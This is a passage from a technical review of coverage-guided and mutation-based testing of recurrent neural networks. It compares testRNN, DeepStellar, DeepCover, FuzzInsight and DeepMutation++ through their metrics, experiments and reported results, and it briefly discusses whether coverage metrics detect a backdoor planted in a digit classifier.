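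The part of the claim that still holds has little practical use, because it requires covering every one of billions of patterns. Testers should treat the three metrics as separate measurements and report each one. The same doubt applies to the rest of Huang and colleagues' ranking, which places neuron coverage below temporal coverage and DeepStellar's state and transition coverage below boundary and step-wise coverage.

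### Breeding inputs towards an unmet condition

The first testRNN paper used its metrics to assess tests but not to guide their generation. Huang and colleagues wanted to avoid "gaming against criteria", following advice that Chilenski and Miller had given for conventional software. If a tool produces inputs only to raise a metric, the metric is no longer independent evidence that the testing was thorough.

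The later version of the tool gives up this restraint. It starts with random mutation, and when coverage stops rising it switches to targeted mutation, which chases unmet conditions one at a time. For each condition, a fitness function $J$ measures how far an input is from meeting it. Despite the name, lower is better, and the input meets the condition once $J \le 0$. Writing $\tilde r_t$ and $\tilde d_t$ for the rescaled values of $r_t$ and $d_t$, the functions are

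$$
J_{BC} = 0.8 - \tilde r_t, \qquad J_{SC} = 0.6 - \tilde d_t, \qquad J_{TC} = \sum_{j=1}^{w} \text{dist}(z_j, u_j).
$$

In the last one, $z_j$ is the standardised average of segment $j$ and $u_j$ is the range of its target letter. The distance is zero if the average lies in that range, and otherwise it is the gap to the nearest edge.

Suppose an input has the segment averages (−1.0, 0.9, 0.1, −0.8, 0.2), which read $acbab$, and the tool is looking for $bbcca$:

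| Segment | Average | Present letter | Wanted letter | Wanted range | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | a | b | −0.43 to 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.9 | c | b | −0.43 to 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.1 | b | c | above 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −0.8 | a | c | above 0.43 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 0.2 | b | a | below −0.43 | 0.63 |

The total is 3.23. Now suppose a mutation changes the averages to (−0.7, 0.6, 0.2, −0.5, 0.1). The letters are still $acbab$, so coverage doesn't increase, and a tool guided only by coverage might discard the mutated input. But the input's fitness has improved to 2.13, so targeted mutation would keep it over the original.

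The search itself is a stripped-down genetic algorithm:

1. Start with the existing test that comes closest to meeting the condition.
2. Rank the candidates by fitness and keep the best $k$ as parents.
3. Apply random mutation to each parent $n$ times.
4. Pool the new inputs with their parents and return to step 2.

The loop stops when a candidate meets the condition or after a fixed number of rounds. If the rounds run out, the pseudocode still returns the nearest candidate, even though that candidate covers nothing new. Because the parents stay in the pool, the best fitness never gets worse from one round to the next. Huang and colleagues give no values for $k$, $n$ or the maximum number of rounds, so a reader cannot tell how much computation each new condition required.

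Genetic algorithms normally also use crossover, which combines parts of two parents. Huang and colleagues leave it out because most inputs to RNNs are discrete and a spliced input may be meaningless. For example, half of one SMILES string joined to half of another will often not describe a molecule. Crossover would also conflict with the oracle, though they do not mention this, because the oracle relies on the label of the one seed that each input came from. An input that joined the first half of a rave review to the second half of a complaint would come from two seeds with opposite labels, so it would have no expected answer.

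Without crossover, the search is, in their words, "essentially a greedy search algorithm". A greedy search gets stuck when it must accept a worse input before it can find a better one, and an RNN's memory makes this likely for some patterns. To reach $bbcca$, the input above needs a much higher fourth segment and a lower fifth one. But memory carries over from one step to the next, so a change that raises the fourth segment will tend to raise the fifth as well. For this reason, patterns with a sharp reversal are probably the hardest to reach.

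The fitness function also doesn't account for distance from the seed, so a candidate can meet its condition while being far beyond the distance at which the oracle can count a failure. This may be why failures from targeted mutation were changed more on average than those from random mutation on digits and video, although they were changed less on film reviews. Adding a distance penalty to $J$ would be an easy fix.

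### DeepStellar's map of the hidden states

In DeepStellar, Du and colleagues instead mapped the regions that the network's state visits during training, then measured how much of this map the tests covered, counting both the regions and the transitions between them. Their earlier tool, DeepCruiser, already measured both kinds of coverage.

To build the map, the tool runs the training data through the network and records the state vector at every step. For the digit network these vectors have 128 entries, too many to divide into regions directly, so the tool uses principal component analysis to find the $k$ directions in which the recorded states vary most. It then cuts each direction into $m$ equal intervals, which gives a grid of $m^k$ cells. States in the same cell count as one abstract state.

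Next, the tool counts how often training inputs move from one cell to another and converts the counts into probabilities. If the inputs leave a cell 200 times and go to its right-hand neighbour 50 of those times, that transition has a probability of 0.25. The cells and transition probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one.

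Du and colleagues illustrate the map with two recordings, "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature", played to a speech recogniser. On a grid with three directions and five intervals, their paths stay together at first and separate towards the end. The two paths share 71% of all the cells that appear in either one, and 64% of all the transitions.

The basic coverage metrics follow directly. Let $\hat S_M$ and $\hat\delta_M$ be the cells and transitions seen in training, and $\hat S_T$ and $\hat\delta_T$ those seen in the tests. Then

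$$
\text{state coverage} = \frac{|\hat S_T \cap \hat S_M|}{|\hat S_M|}, \qquad
\text{transition coverage} = \frac{|\hat\delta_T \cap \hat\delta_M|}{|\hat\delta_M|}.
$$

Two variants weight each cell or transition by how often it occurred in training, and the tester can reverse the weights to emphasize rare ones. A fifth metric, boundary state coverage, measures how many of the cells not visited in training, but within $n$ grid steps of the training region, the tests have entered. Such cells are very hard to reach. On the digit network, even 10,000 adversarial images, added to 100 ordinary ones, reached only 1.5% of the cells within three steps. Despite its similar name, testRNN's boundary coverage is a different metric, which concerns extreme values at a given step.

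Du and colleagues state that transition coverage subsumes state coverage, meaning that tests which cover every transition also cover every state. testRNN could have defended a modest ranking of this kind, which holds without any special settings.

DeepStellar uses the same loop as DeepCruiser and steers the search only by selecting inputs that increase coverage, which here means entering a new cell or making a new transition. It has no counterpart to testRNN's fitness function, so it doesn't reward an input for nearly reaching a new cell. However, its map doesn't include step numbers. "Horrible" can push the state into the same cell whether it is the 450th word or the 451st, and the tool will count that as one behaviour. In theory, this makes DeepStellar the better fit for text, though Du and colleagues tried it only on digits and speech.

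### How fine should the grid be?

The result depends heavily on how the search is steered. Du and colleagues mapped their digit LSTM with 13 different grids, five of which are shown in the table. The last column gives the number of transitions per visited cell.

| Directions, intervals | Cells in the grid | Cells visited | Transitions | Transitions per visited cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 25 | 28 | 162 | 5.8 |
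| 3, 10 | 1,000 | 632 | 6,186 | 9.8 |
| 3, 40 | 64,000 | 21,458 | 128,225 | 6.0 |
| 6, 10 | 1,000,000 | 24,276 | 96,749 | 4.0 |
| 6, 40 | 4.1 billion | 194,765 | 213,978 | 1.1 |

The first row has three more visited cells than the grid contains. Du and colleagues do not explain this, but they mention that the grid can extend beyond its original bounds, so the extra cells may lie just outside them.

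On the coarsest grid, states that have little in common share a cell, and 100 ordinary test images were enough to cover 86% of the map's states. On the finest grid, a visited cell has only 1.1 onward transitions on average, so most cells must have a single known exit with a probability of 1. The Markov chain is then little more than a record of the paths that the training images took. Nearly any new image will leave those paths, even if the network does nothing unusual with it.

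A coverage rate from DeepStellar can therefore be interpreted only alongside the grid that produced it. For one of the speech recognisers, the same 100 recordings covered 67.9% of the states with three directions and ten intervals, 13.7% with six directions and ten intervals, and 1.7% with six directions and twenty intervals. Du and colleagues chose three directions and ten intervals to steer the search because their earlier experiments showed that grids of this kind respond to small changes in the input. This is a sensible way to choose a grid, but a tester has to repeat the experiments for every new network.

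Huang and colleagues object that nobody knows how faithfully the Markov chain represents the network, so a corner case in the chain may not be one in the network, and vice versa. The objection is fair, because the network's next state depends on its exact present state and the next input, and the chain keeps neither. Principal component analysis adds another risk, since the directions in which the states vary most may not be the ones that determine the network's answer. However, the objection also applies to testRNN, because a single sum per step is a much cruder summary of 128 numbers than three principal components are.

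### Clusters instead of squares

*DeepCover* keeps the map but divides it by k-means clustering instead of a grid, whose cells are the same size however densely the states are packed. The clustering sorts the recorded states into a chosen number of groups so that each state is close to the centre of its group. Each group becomes one state of a simplified machine. When a later test produces a state too far from the nearest centre at the edge of the map, the tool creates a new group for it.

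To decide how many groups to use, Golshanrad and Faghih, who built the tool, score each map by where the network's reading of the training inputs ends. Purity is the share of these endings that carry the most common predicted label in their group. It is high if each group contains, say, almost only 3s. Richness is the average number of endings in the groups that contain any. The overall score, which they call goodness, is

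$$
\text{goodness} = \text{purity}^{10} \times \text{richness}.
$$

For an LSTM that reads digits, the best maps compared as follows:

| Map | States | Purity | Richness | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStellar's grid | 655 | 76% | 163 | 10.7 |
| DeepCover's clusters | 25 | 93% | 2,500 | 1,236.7 |

A map with 25 states that separates the digits better than one with 655 is an improvement for anyone who wants to understand the network. The enormous gap in goodness is less impressive than it looks, because richness is the 60,000 training images divided by the number of groups in which a reading ends. Smaller maps therefore score higher by construction, and the tenth power is a choice that the user may change. The grids in the comparison also vary widely in size. For a network with gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM, the supposedly best grid had seven states for ten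 digits and a purity of 19%, while for an LSTM trained on spoken commands it had 187,660 states. Du and colleagues' usual grid gives 606 states for their own digit network with gated recurrent units, so the seven-state grid was probably a poor choice of settings and is weak evidence about grids in general.

A small map is not obviously better for testing, either. DeepCover's six coverage metrics all concern the state in which the network finishes reading. Some measure how many of the training data's final states the tests also end in, with or without the same predicted label. Others count endings in a state that training inputs only passed through, or in a new state outside the map, and two use weights based on how often each combination of label and state occurred in training. On the digit LSTM, training inputs already ended in 24 of the 25 states. The metric for endings in states that were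 previously only passed through therefore has one state to cover, so its value can only be 0% or 100%, which is too coarse to guide a search. Golshanrad and Faghih use these metrics to rate finished sets of tests, not to generate new ones. Because the metrics depend only on the end of the path, they also leave out most of the temporal information that made a map of the memory attractive.

Few researchers have continued this line of work for RNNs. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 studies published up to April 2025 and lists only three tools with coverage metrics designed for recurrent networks: DeepStellar, testRNN and *RNN-Test* (2019). The list omits DeepCover. RNN-Test checks whether entries of the hidden state reach their maximum and which ranges the cell state visits. Markov chains have since been applied to networks without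 recurrence, with layers taking the place of time steps. Guo and colleagues describe a 2025 metric called Markov Chain Coverage, which follows the most influential neurons from layer to layer and measures how far the transitions between them depart from those in the training data.

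## Does covering more of the network's behaviour find more failures?

In testRNN's own experiments, targeted mutation greatly increased coverage but found only slightly more failures. Du and colleagues report a much larger benefit for DeepStellar, but Huang and colleagues did not see that benefit when they ran the tool themselves. The gain in variety is more dependable, since targeted mutation produced failures from more of the seeds. A simple rule for rotating the seeds might achieve the same thing with less computation.

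### Random against targeted mutation in testRNN

For each of their four networks, Huang and colleagues took 200 seeds from the training data and generated two test sets of equal size, one by random mutation alone and the other by random mutation followed by targeted mutation. The figures are averages over five runs. A failing seed is one with at least one mutated version that counted as a failure.

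| Network | Tests | Failures, random | Failures, targeted | Failing seeds, random | Failing seeds, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 226 | 244 | 18 | 32 |
| Film reviews | 10,000 | 308 | 367 | 88 | 97 |
| Molecules | 2,000 | 812 | 834 | 190 | 194 |
| Video | 10,000 | 3,613 | 4,201 | 112 | 156 |

Coverage changed as follows when the tool added targeting:

| Network | Boundary | Step-wise | Temporal |
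|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 57% → 100% | 52% → 100% | 66% → 79% |
| Film reviews | 84% → 100% | 40% → 58% | 77% → 82% |
| Molecules | 95% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 95% |
| Video | 82% → 100% | 90% → 100% | 31% → 66% |

On digits, boundary and step-wise coverage nearly doubled while failures rose by 8%. On video, temporal coverage more than doubled and failures rose by 16%. The molecule network shows almost no effect, but there was little room for improvement because random mutation had already covered over 90% of the conditions on every metric and produced failures from 95% of the seeds.

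The increase on digits may be due to chance. Huang and colleagues do not report how much the five runs varied. If the failures were independent, the difference between two such averages would have a standard deviation of about 10, so a difference of 18 would be at most weak evidence of a real increase. But about 18 seeds accounted for all 226 failures, so the failures were far from independent and the real variation was probably larger.

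Targeted mutation made larger changes to the digits and video, which may explain part of the increase in failures there, since larger changes tend to cause more failures regardless of coverage. The film reviews are better evidence that higher coverage finds more failures, because failures rose by 19% even though the changes were smaller.

Targeted mutation may also have used more computation than random mutation. If the 10,000 tests don't include the candidates it tried and discarded, it ran the network many more times, and random mutation might have found as many failures with the same number of runs.

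The number of failing seeds is more interesting than the total number of failures, because repeated failures on one seed inflate it less. On digits, random mutation produced about 12.6 failures per failing seed, while targeted mutation produced 7.6 but made nearly twice as many seeds fail. On video, the share of seeds that failed rose from 56% to 78%.

### Do failures raise coverage?

Huang and colleagues also tested whether failing inputs increase coverage. They added mutated inputs that had passed the oracle until coverage stopped rising easily, then added inputs that had failed. Coverage rose again, and the temporal coverage of the film-review network rose steeply. Failing inputs therefore seem to produce memory patterns that passing inputs seldom produce.

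This doesn't show that searching for new patterns will find failures, because most new patterns could be harmless even if most failures involve one. The experiment also lacks a comparison with an equal number of new passing inputs from another source.

Du and colleagues made such a comparison for a speech recogniser. They added either 1,100 adversarial recordings or 1,100 lightly altered ones to 100 original recordings.

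| Grid | Measure | Originals only | With lightly altered | With adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 directions, 10 intervals | States | 67.9% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| 3 directions, 10 intervals | Transitions | 23.5% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| 6 directions, 10 intervals | States | 13.7% | 26.0% | 35.4% |
| 6 directions, 10 intervals | Transitions | 0.8% | 3.4% | 6.4% |

On the coarser grid, which later guided the search, the lightly altered recordings raised state coverage as much as the adversarial ones. On the finer grid, coverage differed between the two groups. Du and colleagues suggest that this may be because the adversarial recordings led to more wrong words. That is plausible, since the attack forced the system to output an entirely different command, which is a more drastic failure than getting one word wrong.

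### DeepStellar's six-hour runs

DeepStellar reports the most impressive numbers in favour of coverage. Du and colleagues tested two digit-recognition networks, one an LSTM and the other built from gated recurrent units (GRUs). Every run started from the same 100 correctly classified images, and every method had six hours. State guidance keeps images that reach new cells of the map, and transition guidance keeps those that make new transitions. The other methods were random testing, which ignores coverage, and DeepTest, an older tool that uses neuron coverage on the unrolled network. The results are averages of five runs.

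| Network | Method | Failures | State coverage | Transition coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | State guidance | 87,596 | 97.8% | 53.4% |
| LSTM | Transition guidance | 41,614 | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| LSTM | Random | 2,219 | 86.2% | 73.9% |
| LSTM | DeepTest | 300 | 65.4% | 26.2% |
| GRU | State guidance | 69,777 | 95.9% | 42.8% |
| GRU | Transition guidance | 35,228 | 96.0% | 93.9% |
| GRU | Random | 19,738 | 88.8% | 71.8% |
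| GRU | DeepTest | 244 | 69.0% | 21.3% |

State guidance found 39 times as many failures as random testing on the LSTM but only 3.5 times as many on the GRU network. The ratios differ almost entirely because random testing found only 2,219 failures on the LSTM and nearly nine times as many on the GRU network. The two networks are almost equally accurate (98.7% and 98.6%), and random testing covered similar shares of both maps. Du and colleagues do not explain the low LSTM count. In their abstract, they claim a threefold advantage over random testing, which matches the GRU result and is the more cautious figure to use.

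In this experiment, higher coverage was not associated with more failures. The two guided methods reached the same state coverage on the LSTM, but one found twice as many failures as the other. Random testing covered more transitions than state guidance on both networks and found far fewer failures. Transition guidance did not find the most failures, which it should have done if covering more behaviour were what exposed errors.

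State guidance may work by concentrating the search. The LSTM's map has about ten times as many transitions as cells, so a mutated image enters a new cell much less often than it makes a new transition. The tool therefore probably keeps fewer images and returns to each more often. If those images have already changed several times, they may be close to an error, and another small change will often produce one. This would produce many failures with little variety.

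The published counts can't show whether covering more of the network's behaviour finds more failures. DeepStellar's "unique" failures must be distinct images, because there were only 100 seeds, whereas testRNN's are distinct seeds. DeepStellar's state guidance found an average of 876 failures per seed on the LSTM, but Du and colleagues don't report how many seeds produced failures. They also don't report the total number of tests, so nobody can calculate an adversary rate.

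### The rerun

Huang and colleagues later ran both tools on a digit network, with 100 seeds and 100,000 generated tests for each method.

| Method | Failures | Adversary rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStellar, state guidance | 1,588 | 1.59% |
| DeepStellar, transition guidance | 1,661 | 1.66% |
| testRNN, random mutation | 1,778 | 1.78% |
| testRNN, targeted mutation | 1,830 | 1.83% |

Here DeepStellar's guided search found slightly fewer failures than testRNN's random mutation. The order of its two methods also reversed, although the gap between them was small.

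Running more tests would raise every method's failure count, but it does not explain why state guidance had a 39-fold advantage in Du and colleagues' experiment and a small disadvantage in the rerun. At the rerun's adversary rate of 1.59%, state guidance would have needed about 5.5 million tests to find 87,596 failures, or 255 tests a second for six hours. That is conceivable on their server, which had four graphics processors. But random testing doesn't have to calculate coverage, so it should have been at least as fast. Its 2,219 failures would then mean an adversary rate of 0.04% or less, compared with 1.78% for random mutation in the rerun.

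The definition of random testing could matter more. testRNN returns every mutated input to the pool, so changes build up even without guidance. Du and colleagues do not say whether their random tester did the same. If it started from the 100 seeds each time, the guided methods had the advantage of combining several changes, which could explain much of their success. A fair control would return the same number of passing images to the queue but choose them at random.

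The oracle and the image changes may also have differed. DeepStellar uses conservative settings for changes such as shifts, rotations and brightness, with no distance limit. Shifting a digit by one pixel leaves it readable but alters many pixels along its edges, so the Euclidean distance is large. A limit suited to faint noise would reject most such images. It is unclear whether Huang and colleagues applied their limit of 0.01 to DeepStellar's output, since its failures on two sample seeds had average changes of 0.010 and 0.012. They also don't say which image changes DeepStellar made in the rerun, though they thank its developers for sharing code and settings. If both tools added the same noise, the rerun isolated the selection rule's effect, which was negligible.

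Transition guidance also covered only 63% of the transitions in the rerun, compared with 96% in the original experiment, where coverage had roughly levelled off after six hours. Even the seeds covered less of the map (45% of states instead of 55%), so the network, the map or the choice of seeds must have been different, and the rerun does not refute DeepStellar. But each team's tool won in that team's own experiment, and a tester should not expect a benefit as large as the one first reported.

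Huang and colleagues argue that their failures are also more diverse. For $n$ failing images $x_i$ made from one seed $x_0$, they calculate

$$
\text{Diversity}(T) = -\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n}\cos(x_i-x_0,\;x_j-x_0).
$$

The score is −1 if every image differs from the seed in the same direction and close to 0 if the directions are unrelated. On two seeds, testRNN scored −0.277 and −0.289, while DeepStellar scored −0.468 and −0.438.

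These scores probably reflect the noise more than the search. Most of a digit image is black, and testRNN clips pixel values to the valid range, so noise on the background can only make pixels brighter. Two independent patterns of such noise have an average cosine of $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, if the noise averages zero before clipping. Grey pixels, where nothing needs clipping, lower this a little. Unguided random noise should therefore score about −0.3 on any digit network, roughly what testRNN scored.

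Another comparison in the same paper has a similar weakness. testRNN's tests covered 64% of DeepStellar's transitions, while DeepStellar's tests covered between 5% and 24% of testRNN's conditions, depending on the metric. Huang and colleagues conclude that testRNN can satisfy DeepStellar's metrics but not vice versa. However, the 100 seeds alone covered between 14% and 38% of testRNN's conditions, and a test set that includes its seeds must cover at least as much as they do. The figures are probably low because Huang and colleagues first reduced each tool's tests to a minimal set that preserved coverage on that tool's own metrics, which discards tests that matter only for the other tool's metrics.

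### Can coverage reveal a backdoor?

A backdoor is a rule that an attacker plants in a network by tampering with its training data. The network behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. Ordinary test data will not expose the backdoor, so a measure of unexplored behaviour seems well suited to finding it.

Huang and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks, one clean and one with a backdoor triggered by a small patch of altered pixels. On ordinary test images, the clean network was 99.1% accurate and the backdoored one was 98.7% accurate. On images with the patch, the backdoored network gave the attacker's answer every time, and the clean one gave it 9.5% of the time, which is about chance for ten digits.

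They then measured the coverage of the training images for three digits and checked whether it rose when they added ordinary test images or images with the patch. On the poisoned network, ordinary test images made no difference. Images with the patch did:

| Digit | Boundary | Step-wise | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% → 39% | 18% → 25% | 30% → 33% |
| 6 | 25% → 25% | 18% → 21% | 60% → 63% |
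| 9 | 7% → 7% | 18% → 21% | 27% → 29% |

The patch had no more effect on the clean network than ordinary test images did, so the new behaviour does seem to come from the backdoor. The effect is small, though. The percentages fit a list of 28 step-wise conditions, one for each row of the image, so the patch triggered only one or two that the other images had not.

The testers already had the trigger, so they showed that coverage rises when someone supplies poisoned inputs. Finding such inputs is much harder. A tester who does not know the trigger would have to produce the right patch by adding random noise, which is extremely unlikely. The tester could use targeted mutation to try to meet the unmet step-wise conditions, but any large change in memory at those rows would satisfy them, with or without the patch. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment confirms only that the metrics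 are sensitive to poisoned inputs, and suggest that better detection would require building knowledge of backdoors into the metrics.

### The weak link with robustness

Several researchers soon questioned whether coverage is as useful for neural networks as for ordinary code. According to Guo and colleagues, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Zenan Li, Xiaoxing Ma, Chang Xu and Chun Cao, ICSE 2019) found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and the error rate on natural inputs. The paper attributed the success of high-coverage tests mainly to how the tools generated inputs, a method already close to an adversarial attack.

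Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, studied the question on a larger scale. They trained 25 image classifiers on handwritten digits and small photographs, attacked each one with three methods and retrained it on the results of each attack. This gave 100 networks, including the originals, and took more than 6,100 hours of GPU time. For each network they calculated eight coverage metrics and two kinds of robustness measure. One of the robustness measures, the CLEVER score, estimates how much an input must change before the network's answer can change, so a higher score means a more robust network.

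They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two measures put the networks in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Neuron coverage correlated weakly, and in the wrong direction, with the CLEVER scores (between −0.16 and −0.29). On digits, no other coverage metric had a significant correlation with robustness. On photographs, one had a weak positive correlation and three had negative ones.

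In this part of the study, Dong and colleagues ran the same test images through different networks, so they learned whether networks with higher coverage are more robust. A tester usually has a different question, which is whether tests with higher coverage will find more failures in a single network. There is little reason to expect a network to be robust just because a fixed set of images activates many of its neurons.

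testRNN's molecule results illustrate the difference. Huang and colleagues tested two networks until temporal coverage reached 95% on each. The adversary rate was 37.1% on one and 1.0% on the other. Equal coverage clearly did not mean equal robustness, but Huang and colleagues never used coverage as a measure of robustness here. They used it to decide when to stop testing, and compared the networks by their failures.

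The retraining results are stronger evidence against coverage. Dong and colleagues did not find that retraining on inputs that add more coverage improves robustness more, and for one metric the correlation was negative on photographs. Some correlations changed sign in one family of networks. They tentatively suggest that retraining can produce a substantially different network, whereas fixing a bug leaves most of a program unchanged.

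In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined more directly whether higher coverage finds more failures. They used two gradient-based attacks to generate 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks, including two that steer a car. To vary the coverage, they added a term to each attack that rewards more even activity across the neurons. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and attack success, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make images less natural, with a negative correlation between coverage and naturalness in 44 of 64 results.

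The design may explain part of this negative result. The attack has to find a change that causes an error, keep the change small and spread activity across the neurons. More weight on the last aim leaves less for the others, so the attack is likely to succeed somewhat less often. But any tool guided by coverage faces a similar trade-off, because effort spent on reaching new behaviour isn't available for finding errors directly. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective when generating tests, though they do not call it useless.

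Neither large study included a recurrent network, and both mostly examined neuron-based metrics, which testRNN and DeepStellar were designed to improve on. They therefore cannot show that temporal or transition coverage fails in the same way. But the papers that introduced these newer metrics do not show a strong relationship between coverage and failures either, and *RNN-Test*, which did use recurrent networks, reports a weak correlation.

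### Is variety the real benefit?

Huang and colleagues knew of the criticism from Li's and Dong's teams and largely accepted it. They thought that a coverage metric need not correlate strongly with adversarial examples, and that its purpose is to help testers with a limited budget find defects that are "as diverse and natural as possible". If nobody knows which inputs a system will receive in use, a few dozen failures spread over many ordinary images are more useful than a thousand around one unusual image.

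This is a reasonable aim, and it fits the rise in failing seeds better than the rise in failures. A tool meant to provide variety should be judged by how many seeds, classes or kinds of error it reaches, but researchers seldom report these numbers. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, 36 studies of test generation counted failures or measured their rate, while only three counted the seeds that produced them. Nine measured the diversity of the errors in some way.

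A 2024 study by Yan and colleagues, described in the survey by Guo and colleagues, partly supports the variety argument. The study compared test sets of equal size. Neuron coverage rose when a set included more classes, especially when it had few to begin with, but did not rise reliably with the number of errors. Surprise coverage, which is based on how far an input's internal representation lies from those of the training data, showed the reverse pattern. A tester may therefore have to choose between a metric that reflects variety and one that reflects errors.

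*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* reports that Neural Coverage, a newer metric from 2023, violates the basic requirements that adding tests should never lower coverage and that the order of the tests should not affect it. If a tool used such a metric to keep only inputs that raise coverage, its choice of inputs could be arbitrary.

Starting with varied seeds is also an easier way to get variety. When Huang and colleagues took their 100 seeds from all ten digit classes instead of one, temporal coverage rose from 38% to 79% and boundary coverage from 10% to 95%. They reasonably present this as evidence that the metrics respond to different functions of the network, but a tester can include all ten digits without a coverage metric.

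Guo and colleagues conclude that the effect of coverage guidance on test generation has not been studied enough. Only eight of the studies they reviewed examined what the guidance itself contributed. The rest mostly evaluated whole tools, where the effect of guidance is hard to separate from the effects of the choice of seeds, image changes and oracle.

### FuzzInsight's 84 configurations

*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) varied two of these ingredients independently. It tested all 21 combinations of seven coverage metrics and three rules for choosing the next seed on four image datasets, for 84 configurations in total. Each run started with every test image that the network classified correctly and lasted up to 15,000 rounds. The tool applied changes such as fog, rain, blur and altered brightness, and counted an image as a failure if the network then misclassified it.

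Three of the metrics track individual neurons. The other four measure how unusual the network's final internal representation of an image is compared with the training data. The simplest of these, latent space class dispersion (LSCD), measures how far that representation is from the average for training images of the same class.

The choice of metric greatly affected running time but had little effect on the results. LSCD took an average of 128 minutes per run, while the slowest metric, which divides each neuron's range into 1,500 sections and checks them all, took more than two days. A search guided by one metric usually reached about the same coverage on another metric as a search guided by that other metric. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, a search guided by the slow metric covered 75.8% of that metric's own conditions, while a search guided by LSCD covered 79.8% of them.

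The rule for choosing seeds mattered much more. Vekariya and colleagues measured the share of original seeds that produced at least one failure, which is essentially testRNN's count of failing seeds.

| Rule | How it chooses | Seeds that produced a failure |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFuzz | Mostly from the newest mutated inputs | 7.0% |
| DeepHunter | Less often the more an input has already been used | 64.6% |
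| Equalized Sampling | Limits the number of mutations per original seed | 77.6% |

Equalized Sampling, their own rule, limits each seed to 100 mutations by default. Its advantage over DeepHunter ranged from 18 percentage points on traffic signs to less than one on house numbers. Changing the coverage metric made a negligible difference to the share of seeds used. The limit, which ignores the network's internal behaviour, did more to increase variety than any change of metric.

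Retraining the networks on the failures raised average accuracy on failures found by other configurations from 2.8% to 80.4%, again with little difference between metrics. With TensorFuzz's narrow choice of seeds, retraining reduced accuracy on the original test images by an average of 21 percentage points, and by 43 on CIFAR-100. With Equalized Sampling, accuracy on those images hardly changed.

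Those figures are probably too favourable. Vekariya and colleagues used the test images as seeds, then checked the retrained networks' accuracy on the same images, so the networks had already learned from altered copies of them. The failures from other configurations also came from those images and the same kinds of change. The comparison between seed rules is still informative, but the gains do not show how the networks would handle new photographs or unfamiliar kinds of damage. Guo and colleagues describe a less encouraging 2024 study, in which test generators produced many redundant failures from a few types of change, and fine-tuning on them made networks more fragile.

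FuzzInsight also includes no run without coverage guidance, so the similar results from its seven metrics could mean that all of them are useful or that the tool works about as well without any. Because the study tested only image classifiers, it cannot show whether metrics that track memory over time would outperform the others. Vekariya and colleagues expect their approach to transfer to text but leave that for future work.

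For an RNN, the missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. A tester could run testRNN's loop with random mutation, with random mutation and a limit on mutations per seed, and with targeted mutation, keeping the seeds, input changes, oracle and number of network runs the same. If the limit alone raised the number of failing digit seeds from 18 to about 32, there would be little reason to use temporal coverage. If targeted mutation still found failures on seeds where the limited search had tried and found none, that would be the first good evidence that tracking the network's memory helps.

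## What does mutating the network itself reveal?

Model mutation lets a tester disturb an RNN's memory directly, or change the weights that control it, and check whether the network's answer changes. Input mutation can only disturb the memory indirectly, through the choice of input. Model mutation is fairly good at showing which inputs, and which words within them, leave a network close to changing its answer. It was originally meant to measure the quality of a set of tests, but the evidence that it does this well is weaker.

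### How DeepMutation++ alters a network

*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) described two ways to make mutants of a neural network. (It is unrelated to the later tool of the same name by Tufano and colleagues.) The tester can either put a fault into the training data or training program and retrain, or alter the trained network directly, which is much faster. *DeepMutation++* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) extended the second method to recurrent networks with nine new operators.

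Static operators change the weights before the network reads anything. An RNN uses the same weights at every step, so one altered weight affects how it processes every word. The resulting mutant is an ordinary network that the tester can run on any number of reviews.

Dynamic operators alter a state or a gate at one chosen time step and leave the weights unchanged. Each mutant exists only for one run on one input. For an LSTM, the tester can alter the input, forget or output gate, the candidate values $g_t$, or all of them together.

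The operators make four kinds of change:

- Noise adds small random amounts to the chosen numbers.
- Reduced precision keeps only a set number of digits, so that 0.7364 might become 0.7.
- Clearing wipes a state or gate, presumably by setting it to zero.
- Resetting takes two step numbers, one where the run stops and one where it restarts, so the network apparently carries on with the memory it had at a different step.

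An LSTM's cell state is $c_t = f_t * c_{t-1} + i_t * g_t$, so clearing the forget gate at "not" in "This movie is not awesome" removes everything the cell state held from "This movie is". Clearing the input gate keeps the old contents but stores nothing new at "not". Clearing the output gate leaves the cell state intact but zeroes the hidden state, so the network computes its gates for "awesome" without information from the earlier words. The published testRNN experiments did not test for a forget gate that closes at the wrong word, but a tester can close it with a dynamic operator.

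The drawback of that directness is that a disturbance can expose a weakness that no input would ever trigger. A gate's value comes from the function $\sigma$, which never returns exactly zero, so no review could set a gate to zero.

A heavily damaged mutant gives different answers on almost every input, so it reveals nothing about any particular one. DeepMutation++ therefore keeps a mutant only if its accuracy exceeds a chosen fraction of the original network's. With a fraction of 0.9, mutants of a network that classifies 86.2% of reviews correctly would need an accuracy above 77.6%. This filter suits static mutants, but a dynamic mutant exists for only one run and has no test accuracy to check, so the tester has to judge what size of disturbance is reasonable.

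### Two killing scores

The killing score of an input $x$ is the share of mutants whose answer differs from the original network's. For an original network $m$ and a set of mutants $M$,

$$
K(x) = \frac{|\{m' \in M : m'(x) \neq m(x)\}|}{|M|}.
$$

Suppose a tester makes ten static mutants of a review network and runs them on two reviews that the original network correctly calls complaints. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

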